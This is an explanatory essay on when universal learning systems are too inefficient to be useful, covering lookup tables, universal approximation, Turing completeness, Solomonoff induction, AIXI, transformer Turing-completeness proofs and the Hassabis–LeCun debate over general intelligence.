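# When a Universal Learning System Is Too Inefficient to Work: Impossibility, Feasibility and Claims of General AI

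## What universality, resources and growth mean

A learning system is universal if, with unlimited resources, it could represent or compute every function in some stated class. A function here is any rule that gives one output for each input, such as a move for each chess position or a label for each photograph. Mathematicians have proved that several kinds of machine, including neural networks, are universal. The proofs set no limit on the resources used, and people still debate how useful they are without one. In a related dispute, reported by The Decoder in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun denied that general intelligence exists, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence.

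The simplest universal system is a lookup table, which lists every possible input with its correct output. Such a table can compute any function on a finite set of inputs without error, but it can need too many rows to be practical. An input of n bits (zeros or ones) needs a table of 2ⁿ rows, because each added bit doubles the number of possible inputs. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 rows, which fit in 128 kilobytes if the answers are yes or no. For 100 bits, it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. For 1,000 bits, about two lines of printed text, the number of rows has 302 digits.

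Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, used a lookup table to ask what could stop a computer from passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The table lists every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits and, beside each, what a particular person would reply. That limit is a very generous allowance for everything two people would exchange before one concluded that the other was conscious. Because the table is finite, a computer could in principle run it, so any fundamental obstacle to passing the test must lie outside the theory of what is computable. But the table would have something like 2 to the power 10²⁰ rows, a number about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits long.

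A table takes the most space of any way to store a function, and many functions can be stored in far less. Multiplying two 500-bit numbers is a function with 1,000 input bits, so its table also has a 302-digit number of rows, yet the method children learn at school takes roughly 500², or 250,000, steps. Multiplication has structure that a short procedure can use. Most functions have no such structure, as counting shows. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different yes-or-no functions on n bits, because each of the table's 2ⁿ rows can hold either answer, and there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Fewer than one function in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full column of answers, which for 20-bit inputs is about a million bits long.

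So a system that had to handle every function in the class would need close to the table's resources for almost all of them, whatever its design. A universal system can be efficient only on some functions, and the hope is that the functions people care about are among the rare ones with structure.

### The theorems behind the word "universal"

For neural networks the basic result is the universal approximation theorem. Take a network with a single hidden layer. Each of its N units multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

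G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took σ to be any continuous S-shaped curve that tends to 0 at one end and 1 at the other, even if it does not rise steadily in between. He proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every tolerance ε > 0, some choice of N, weights and constants gives |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous activation function works if it is bounded and not constant, so it need not be S-shaped. Model families that can approximate every continuous function in this way are called universal approximators.

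Neither theorem limits N, and Cybenko's proof shows why. He supposed that the networks could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily closely. By standard results in analysis, there would then be a nonzero measure (a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube) under which the weighted total of every possible hidden unit's output was exactly zero. But steepening an S-shaped unit turns it into a step, so the measure would have to give zero to the part of the cube on either side of any flat cut. Only the zero measure does that, which contradicts the supposition and proves the theorem. The argument never constructs a network, so it gives no value for N. Other mathematicians have since given constructive proofs, but they prove the same statement, which sets no limit on N.

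Cybenko wrote that he had shown only that an approximation exists, and that he strongly suspected "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms". He based this suspicion on how badly other approximation methods perform as the number of input variables rises. Four years later, Barron (1993) gave a partial answer in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. He proved that, for functions with a bound on how much high-frequency variation they contain, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of terms.

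Hornik's theorems leave out learning as well as size. He concluded that the layered architecture gives networks "the potential of being universal learning machines", but he used "learning" more loosely than his theorems warrant. They contain no training examples or training procedure. They establish that good weights exist but give no method for finding them.

The other common meaning of "universal" is Turing completeness. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. He showed that one such machine, with a suitable program on its tape, could imitate all the others. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Most programming languages qualify, but a physical computer qualifies only if we imagine that its memory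 could be extended without limit. We can know that a system is Turing complete without knowing how long a program will take to run on it or where the program will come from.

### Four costs

A learning system uses at least four kinds of resources. The first is storage, the number of parameters, table rows or bits needed to hold the function. The second is the number of examples needed to tell the right function from other candidates, which theorists call sample complexity. The third is search, the computation used to find the function once the system has the examples (for a neural network, most of what people call training). The fourth is the computation used to produce each answer afterwards.

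The amounts of each resource a system needs can differ, often greatly. A lookup table for an unknown function on n bits takes little computation to run, since a machine only has to go to the right row, and it involves almost no search. But its storage grows exponentially with n, and so does the number of examples it needs. If nothing is known about the function, the rows already seen give no information about the others, so someone has to supply every row.

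A secret encryption key is almost the opposite case. Suppose an attacker knows the cipher and has a few messages in both plain and encrypted form. The unknown function is "encrypt with this key". The key takes 256 bits to store, encrypting a message takes a tiny fraction of a second, and the few messages are enough to identify the key. All the difficulty is in the search, because an attacker with no better method must try up to 2²⁵⁶ keys.

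Running time can also be the only obstacle. A program that looks for a mathematical proof by generating and checking every string of n symbols is only about a page long, and nobody needs to search for it or train it. But the number of steps it takes to finish grows exponentially with n.

Arguments about AI can confuse whether an efficient program exists with whether anyone could find it efficiently. Aaronson considered the speculation that any program able to pass the Turing test must be exponentially inefficient, so that little could improve on a giant table of conversations. He found no compelling evidence for it. But he credited the mathematician Gil Kalai with a variant that is harder to dismiss, in which an efficient program may exist but take exponential resources to find. Brains would then be no evidence against the difficulty of building AI, because they show that an efficient system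 can exist and run, not that engineers could find another one without exponential resources.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Complexity theorists mainly study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, n. Growth is polynomial if the resources needed rise as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. It is exponential if each unit added to n multiplies the resources needed, as in 2ⁿ.

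| n | n² | n¹⁰ | 2ⁿ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 50 | 2,500 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 60 | 3,600 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

A polynomial algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps is slower than an exponential one that takes 2ⁿ steps for every input size n from 2 to 58. At n = 20 it takes about ten million times as many steps. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the exponential algorithm would finish in a millisecond and the polynomial one in just under three hours. At n = 100 the exponential algorithm would take some 40 trillion years on the same machine, and the polynomial one would still take over 3,000 years, so neither is practical.

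Aaronson raised this objection himself, with more extreme figures. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but the number of steps doubles only when n grows by about 69 million. One that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but hopeless even at n = 2. Some growth rates also fall between polynomial and exponential. He still defended the distinction, partly because it survives almost any change in the details of the computer, and partly because a polynomial procedure that calls another polynomial procedure remains polynomial. But the main defence is empirical. Theorists treat "polynomial" as "fast enough in practice" and "exponential" as "too slow" because this has been true often enough for the problems people have studied.

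Treating polynomial growth in resource use as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible is a good rule of thumb, but its limits matter for claims about AI. We can conclude little from exponential growth without knowing what n measures and how large it gets in use. For polynomial growth, we also need to know the exponent and the constant factor.

### Impossible, infeasible and unaffordable

People say that a machine "cannot" do something in three quite different senses.

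A task is impossible if no amount of resources would accomplish it. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to write a program that takes any other program, with its input, and correctly reports whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved that no such program exists. If there were one, H, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the reverse: D loops forever if H reports "stops", and stops if H reports "loops". H would then be wrong about what D does when run on its own text, however fast the computer is. There is a simpler example for neural networks. Hornik pointed out that if the activation function is a polynomial of degree d, a one-layer network can compute only polynomials of degree d or less, however many units it has.

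Something is infeasible if it is possible in principle but needs more resources than anyone could ever obtain. For example, trying every 256-bit key is simple and certain to succeed, but it is infeasible because there are about 10⁷⁷ keys.

Something is unaffordable today if it exceeds present budgets but not foreseeable ones. An example is a training run ten times the size of the largest so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). There may be larger runs, because Epoch AI bases its counts of large models on those that developers have announced and whose computation it can estimate. Epoch AI also finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be about 17 months away.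 Claims of this third kind go out of date, so anyone who makes one should date it.

A small change of wording can turn a question about what is impossible into one about what is infeasible. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. But in 1956, as Aaronson recounts, Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a restricted version, which asks whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can decide that by checking all 2ⁿ candidate strings, but with n = 1,000 the universe would run down long before it finished, so the brute-force method is infeasible. Nobody knows whether every other method is infeasible too. In modern terms, Gödel had asked whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can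 solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Nearly all complexity theorists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

A claim that something "cannot" be done may therefore rest on a proof of impossibility, which covers every method, including those nobody has thought of, or on a finding of infeasibility, which usually covers only one method or the best one known. The fastest known way to factor an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which counts as inefficient, and much of the internet's security has rested on the belief that no method is much faster. That belief is well tested, but it is based on people's failure to find a faster method rather than on a proof. Proofs that rule out every efficient method for an important problem are rare, which is partly why Aaronson saw little hope of proving that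 passing the Turing test takes exponential resources, even if it does.

### Physical ceilings

Physics can make "more than anyone could ever obtain" less vague. Several physical limits could serve as the upper bound, and their values differ widely.

Schneier (2009), in *The Doghouse*, calculated how far a computer could count if it used only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows for each change of a bit. All the energy of a typical supernova, excluding neutrinos, would take a 219-bit counter through its states once. Counting to 2²⁵⁶ would need 2³⁷ times as much, or about 137 billion supernovae, without testing any keys. Goldberg (2001), in *Re: septillion operations per second*, had already pointed out a gap in the argument, in reply to an earlier version in Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The minimum applies to erasing bits, so a reversible computer, which never discards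 information, could in principle avoid this minimum. Nobody has built one capable of such a search, so the conclusion probably holds in practice, but the argument covers only computers that erase information.

A second ceiling, Bremermann's limit, applies to processing speed. The physicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann used mass-energy equivalence and the uncertainty principle to derive a maximum of about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of computer. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that rate for as long as the Earth has existed, would process about 10⁹³ bits. It could not finish testing every combination of inputs to a circuit with 309 on-off inputs.

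The largest limit on computation is the one for the whole universe, which Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe*. He used a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. He multiplied the energy density of matter, ρc², by the volume that light could have crossed since the big bang, about c³t³, and by the age of the universe, t. Dividing by ħ gives ρc⁵t⁴/ħ, or about 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang. By a similar argument from entropy, the matter in the universe can register about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information. Lloyd ignored factors of about ten in these calculations, and he warned that the part about gravity must wait for a full quantum theory of gravity. He estimated that all human-made computers had performed no more than about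 10³¹ operations up to about 2001.

By these figures, a lookup table fails even for short inputs. Storing a yes-or-no answer for every possible 299-bit input, which is fewer than 38 characters of ordinary text, would use up all 10⁹⁰ bits.

The 256-bit key is a less clear case because physical limits alone don't rule out the search. Its 10⁷⁷ candidates are far below Lloyd's 10¹²⁰, and an Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit would get through them in about two minutes if each took one operation. The search is infeasible because nobody is going to build such a computer. Physicists have also proposed schemes in which the energy needed per step could be arbitrarily small, so these limits are less absolute than they look. This hardly matters when the computation required grows exponentially, because raising the limit a millionfold allows only about 20 more bits of input. When it grows polynomially,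 the same increase can make an infeasible problem feasible.

### Worst case and target distribution

All of this assumes that the system must be right on every input, which is usually unnecessary. The worst case is the hardest instance that a problem's definition allows. The target distribution is the set of situations that a system will actually meet, with their frequencies. Complexity theorists call a problem intractable if no algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time, so intractability is a claim about the worst case. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is among the hardest problems in NP and is therefore intractable unless P equals NP, but computers solve newspaper Sudokus almost instantly.

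Hornik's account of universality uses both standards to measure how close a network comes to its target function. One measure is the largest error anywhere on the input set. The other is the average error, weighted by how often each input occurs (he called this weighting the input environment measure). Suppose a network reproduces a function on 20 bits correctly for every input but one. Its largest error is as bad as possible. Its average error is about one in a million if all inputs are equally common, zero if the failing input never occurs, and one half if that input occurs half the time.

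Sometimes a network can meet only the average standard. Suppose it must output 1 inside some region and 0 outside it. Its output is continuous, so it must pass through intermediate values at the border, and Cybenko noted that some wrong decisions there are unavoidable at any network size. He proved that a large enough network can make the total volume of misclassified points arbitrarily small, but noted that this result doesn't guarantee where those points are. If the inputs cluster near the border, a tiny volume of errors can affect a large share of the answers, so a network that does well under one distribution of inputs may do badly under another.

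## The view that a universal learner is already general

In his reply to Yann LeCun in December 2025, which The Decoder quoted at length, Demis Hassabis granted that any practical system must specialise to some degree around the target distribution it is learning. He based this on the no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no learner beats the others on average over all possible problems. But he denied that specialising makes a system less general. He considers a system general if its architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and AI foundation models (large networks trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots) as "approximate Turing Machines", so he thinks both qualify.

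LeCun's main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He added that the champion Magnus Carlsen may not play optimally, but he has finite memory and limited time to decide.

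Hassabis doesn't claim that current models are already artificial general intelligence (AGI). In February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and put it five to ten years away. He called the systems of the time "jagged intelligences" because they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made mistakes in elementary mathematics. They also could not keep learning after deployment or plan coherently over long periods. So he uses "AGI" for what a system can actually do and "general" for what an architecture could learn, a sense in which even a newborn child, who can do almost nothing, is general.

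His argument combines two kinds of universality. A Turing machine runs whatever program is on its tape, but it doesn't learn. Learning anything computable also requires a way to find the right program from data. Theorists have studied both and found that they require very different amounts of resources.

### Learning anything computable

Ray Solomonoff published a universal method of prediction in the 1960s. It gives every program that could run on some universal computer a weight of 2 to the power minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, the method discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far, then scores each possible symbol by the total weight of the remaining programs that output it next. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) credited Solomonoff with uniting three older ideas: Epicurus's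 principle of keeping every explanation that fits, Occam's preference for simple explanations, and probability theory.

The method needs very little data, and the proof is short for a sequence of zeros and ones generated without randomness. Suppose the shortest program that generates the sequence is K bits long. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, provided no program is the beginning of another. Whenever the vote is wrong, the programs that predicted wrongly drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2⁻ᵐ. The K-bit program never drops out and has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so m cannot exceed K. If K is 1,000, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even on an endless sequence.

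Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for sources that are partly random. He showed that the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each next bit, summed over the whole sequence, has an expected total of at most about 0.35K.

A lookup table makes far more mistakes than Solomonoff's method when the function being learned has a short program. For an unknown yes-or-no function on 20 bits, the table has about a million rows, and its first answer for each row is a guess that is wrong about half the time. If the function has a 200-bit program, Solomonoff's method makes at most 200 mistakes. The length of the program depends a little on the choice of universal computer. For a function with no structure, the bound on Solomonoff's mistakes is no better than the table's result.

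However, nobody can run the method. Counting the votes requires knowing which programs will eventually output another symbol and which will run forever without doing so, and this is the halting problem again. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, therefore described it as a gold standard for learning that is known to be incomputable.

### AIXI and the price of a bounded version

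In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action, and he later named the resulting agent AIXI. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, and it aims to maximise its total reward. AIXI isn't given a model of its environment, so it calculates the expected reward of every course of action using a weighted mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and chooses the best.

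Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and that it might overcome every problem of earlier reinforcement-learning methods "except computational" ones. He also pointed out that unlimited computation alone wouldn't make AI trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. He offered AIXI partly as a definition of the AI problem.

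The guarantee about data gets weaker once an agent can act. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical-looking doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, and each locks behind it. Any rule for choosing fails in one of the two possible arrangements, and the agent learns which arrangement it is in only after the door has locked, so no mistake bound like Solomonoff's can cover such cases.

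AIXI is also further from being computable than its inventor, Hutter, first thought. In 2003 he called it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program could produce successive approximations that approach the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that by default even this is impossible, though they also constructed a weaker version that can be approximated this way.

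Hutter designed AIXItl to be computable. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. It accepts only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their future reward. In each cycle it runs all the accepted programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. Its computation time per cycle is on the order of t × 2ˡ.

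If l = 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, then 2ˡ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If each program gets only 1,000 steps, one decision takes about 2 × 10⁹³ steps. That is more than a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could have processed in the Earth's history. At l = 400, one decision would use up Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations for the entire universe even if each program ran for a single step. The 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimated for training Grok 4 would be enough for one decision over programs of 58 bits, about seven characters, with a billion steps each.

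AIXItl beats agents limited to l bits and t steps per cycle, but it uses about 2ˡ times as many steps itself. The theorem doesn't show that this is a good use of so much computation, and another design with the same amount might do much better.

In 2002 Hutter published another universal algorithm, which he called the fastest and shortest for all well-defined problems. It works on problems with a formal specification. It spends part of its time searching all possible mathematical proofs for ones showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit, and part of its time running the best program proved so far. For any program with such a proof, the algorithm's running time is at most five times the proved limit, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus another constant. Neither constant depends on the size of the input, so for large enough inputs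 the algorithm is close to the best that anyone could prove correct. But the last constant includes the time needed to find the proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, well under a page, it is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, which is too many to ignore for any input that anyone will ever have.

### Transformers as Turing machines

Most foundation models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output the next one. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions in the context window, the text the model can read at once. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of successive operations before it outputs a token. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result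 that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can handle. Complexity theorists believe that evaluating long nested logical formulas is outside this class.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, removes this limit because the model can continue from what it has written. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing complete if they can feed their output back in this way. In later constructions, such as one by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal in 2024, tokens record the steps of a Turing machine directly. One token might give the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along the tape. To take the next step, the transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current position.

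A simulation of this kind needs roughly one token per machine step. This overhead is small in theory but can be large in practice. At 100 tokens a second, a billion steps would take about 116 days. The early constructions also need a context window that holds the whole history, and numbers whose precision increases with the length of the computation.

More recent work has tried to remove these requirements, usually by accepting some other drawback. Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) fixed both the number of parameters and their precision. Their transformer uses its window as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the other end. To simulate one move along the tape, it may have to pass the entire tape through the queue, so each machine step can require as many tokens as the tape has cells in use. With a million cells in use, the billion-step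 computation would take about 317,000 years at the same speed.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduce this slowdown by using several queues of very different lengths. Short queues hold the symbols the machine will need soon, and long queues, which it seldom has to go through, hold the rest. With s cells in use, the slowdown falls from s to sᶜ, where the exponent c shrinks as the product of the number of attention heads and the number of layers grows. For a product of 6,000, which they consider realistic for modern language models, they calculated that sᶜ is at most 2 for any memory of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells, so almost no slowdown remains apart from constant factors.

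Most of these proofs use "hard" attention, which selects single positions, while real models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to softmax in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. But their simulation takes exponentially many written steps, according to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction needs only about one token per step of the computation, but the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. They estimated that the 16-bit numbers common in practice are precise enough for this construction up to contexts of about 10³⁸ tokens. In a variant, the model occasionally replaces its notes with a summary, so the context window has to hold only the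 memory in use.

The newest construction, from Zhou and Lu's *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), carries out some of the steps inside the model instead of writing them out. It runs the same block of layers L times before each token, which divides both the number of written tokens and the length of the window by L. But the block still runs the same number of times in total, so the model does just as much computation, and the total stored memory is also unchanged. Zhou and Lu also assume that the input is already in the model's memory in the right arrangement, and they don't count the work of putting it there.

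| Construction | Written tokens for t machine steps | Context window | What else must grow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pérez and colleagues; Merrill and Sabharwal | t | input length + t | precision, as log t |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers* | t × s | s | nothing |
| Li and Wang | t × sᶜ | s | nothing, for a fixed c |
| Jiang and colleagues | exponential in t | exponential in t | precision, as t |
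| Brösamle and Eckstein, one long chain | t | t | depth and width, as log t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | t | s | depth and width, as log s |
| Zhou and Lu | t × sᶜ / L | s / L | nothing, for a fixed c; L passes per token |

*Growth rates without constant factors; s is the number of memory cells the machine uses.*

Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that most of the proofs don't apply to models in actual use, which have a fixed window and fixed precision. In those proofs, either the window or the precision grows with the task, so they describe a family of ever larger models rather than any single model. What a fixed model can compute depends on the software that decides which text to show it. If the software summarises the text whenever the window is full, the whole system has a fixed amount of memory and cannot even check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical.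 If the software appends each new token to the end of a queue and moves the window along, the system can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input. If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing complete. But if the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever model it contains, so the result is not evidence of what the model can do.

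I think this objection does only limited damage to Hassabis's claim, since he said "approximate".

 

A laptop also has a fixed memory, yet people find it useful to treat it as a general-purpose computer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different texts that fit in a million-token window has about five million digits, so a fixed memory still leaves a great deal of room. The limit matters when a task needs more working memory than the window holds and a summary would lose something essential.

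### Running a program and finding one

All of these simulations start from a known program, and the mathematicians choose the transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out that program. The best argument for Hassabis's view is that a general-purpose machine loses very little speed on known programs by not being built for one task. For example, a Turing machine with two tapes can imitate one with any fixed number of tapes, and the slowdown grows only with the logarithm of the running time, which is about 30 for a billion steps.

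Universal learners need so much computation because they have to find the right program. In AIXItl's running time of t × 2ˡ, the factor t comes from running a program and the factor 2ˡ comes from considering all the candidates. In Hutter's fastest algorithm, the factor of five comes from running the program and the enormous constant comes from the search. In an extreme case, a universal learner could find a cipher's secret key "given enough time", but it could need up to 2²⁵⁶ trials.

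Several of the people who proved the transformer results make the same distinction. Brösamle and Eckstein stress that training isn't guaranteed to find a computation just because a network can express it. They note that transformers are hard to train even on simple automata, which their theorem covers. Their Sudoku experiments were more encouraging. Small transformers, trained to imitate a standard search procedure, reliably solved very hard puzzles when summaries kept the context short. Models of the same size that wrote one long chain failed beyond a certain length, though larger models did better.

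Kraus and colleagues asked what a transformer can learn from short chains of thought if it must then continue correctly on longer ones. In an idealised model of training, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking position, they proved that such learning is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, the class a transformer can already handle without a chain of thought. If the vocabulary may grow with the problem, so that each cell of a Turing machine's tape has its own label, the transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine, with a chain only a constant factor longer than the computation. So whether a transformer can learn to use the extra power of chain of thought can depend on the format of the written steps.

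A defender of Hassabis's view can fairly answer that nobody trains a network by trying every program. The factor 2ˡ applies to one exhaustive method and doesn't prove that every method is as slow. Brains and foundation models do find useful programs, with an amount of computation that evolution or a company could supply. But they succeed because they have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others, that suits the problems they meet. The argument then depends on that bias, which Turing completeness doesn't supply. A learner with a badly chosen bias could be just as universal and never learn anything useful.

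### When time and memory run out

"Given enough time and memory" is a good reply to someone who claims that a machine could never learn some computable task, even with unlimited resources. It moves the dispute from what is impossible to what is infeasible, but it doesn't settle what a system will learn with the resources it has. A short program that carried out AIXItl's search would meet Hassabis's condition about as well as any foundation model, but it would be useless on existing computers. If that program counts as general, then this kind of generality has been available for decades and cannot be what makes brains or recent models impressive.

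Hassabis's other remarks suggest that he wants more than this. In New Delhi he praised the brain for being "sample-efficient", because it doesn't need to take in the whole internet to understand things. He also proposed testing for AGI by training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Both remarks concern what a learner achieves with limited data. LeCun's side of the dispute starts from the same idea, that a capacity shouldn't count if using it would take more resources than anyone has.

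Chess and the 747 are better evidence than the appeal to Turing machines because finite brains produced them. They show that a learner shaped by one set of problems can succeed on very different ones. But these examples are all successes. Many people produced them over centuries, using writing and tools, and we have no list of the computable things those people were unable to learn. The examples support the claim that humans can learn a broad range of things, which is weaker than the claim that they can learn anything computable.

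Taken literally, the stronger claim is false for any single computable learner, even one with unlimited time and data. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, showed this in a 2006 paper on universal prediction. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the earlier bits, so the predictor is wrong every time. The sequence is also computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction.

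That program is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. So a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more, which means a powerful computable predictor cannot be simple. Legg also proved that such predictors exist for every n, so their power has no upper limit. Solomonoff's method is exempt from the theorem only because it isn't computable. Legg also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that, beyond some level of complexity, a given system of mathematics cannot prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, even when it can.

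Hassabis could repair his claim by limiting it to things that can be computed within a stated time. The sequence that defeats a predictor takes at least as long to generate as the predictor's own answers. If the predictor is allowed to run longer than the time limit on sequences, the limit therefore excludes the sequence that would defeat it. A single algorithm can then learn every sequence within the limit by testing all the programs, but this again requires an exponential search.

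Legg's theorem is much less of a problem for large trained models. A network with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to write down, so the theorem allows it to be a very powerful predictor, but doesn't show that training will produce one. The code for the training procedure is tiny by comparison. Most of the complexity in the finished model has to come from its training data and from the random choices made during training, so data, which Hassabis mentioned in brackets, is one of the larger requirements.

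## The view that generality without efficiency does not count

Yann LeCun replied to Hassabis on X on 22 December 2025. He agreed that a trained human brain with unlimited pens and paper is Turing complete, since a person who knows the rules can carry out any program by hand. But he argued that intelligence always has to work with limited resources, so what a brain could do with endless paper is weak evidence of how general it is.

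LeCun gives a system credit only for what it can do with the time and memory it really has, which is a stricter standard than polynomial time. A person who writes down one step a second would need about 32 years to repeat one second of work by a computer that does a billion steps a second. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors like this because they don't change how running time grows with the size of the problem, but the difference matters to a chess player with two hours on the clock.

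LeCun has judged neural networks in the same way. In an older interview, IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he said that a two-layer network fed an image's pixels directly would have to be impractically big to recognise objects accurately. The universal approximation theorem covers such networks, but he objected to the size they would need to be.

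At a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun said he thought machines could reach human-level intelligence, but he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" because humans are "highly specialized". In February 2026, in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said people mistake human intelligence for general intelligence because they can only imagine problems they can understand.

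### Counting the functions of one eye

In his reply to Hassabis, LeCun supported the claim with a calculation. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a million bits. A visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, is then a yes-or-no function of those bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, a number with 301,030 digits, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions.

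The brain has far fewer possible settings. Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* puts the number of synapses, the connections between its 100 billion neurons, at 100 trillion. At 32 bits per synapse, describing all their strengths takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. Two brains with identical settings compute the same function, so the settings allow at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) functions. To find what share of all functions this is, we subtract one exponent from the other. The smaller exponent has only 16 digits and the larger has 301,030, so the subtraction hardly changes the larger one and the share is practically zero.

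LeCun had made the same argument in an earlier interview, which AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun* transcribes. In the interview, he gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of inputs, but the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that "we are ridiculously specialized".

The details of the estimate do not change the result either. For example, the estimate leaves out the wiring. Naming the neuron at the far end of each synapse takes about 37 bits, which would roughly double the total. But the brain would fail the test with an optic nerve of only 52 fibres, because an arbitrary function of 52 bits takes 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits to specify, and doubling the brain's capacity would allow only one more fibre.

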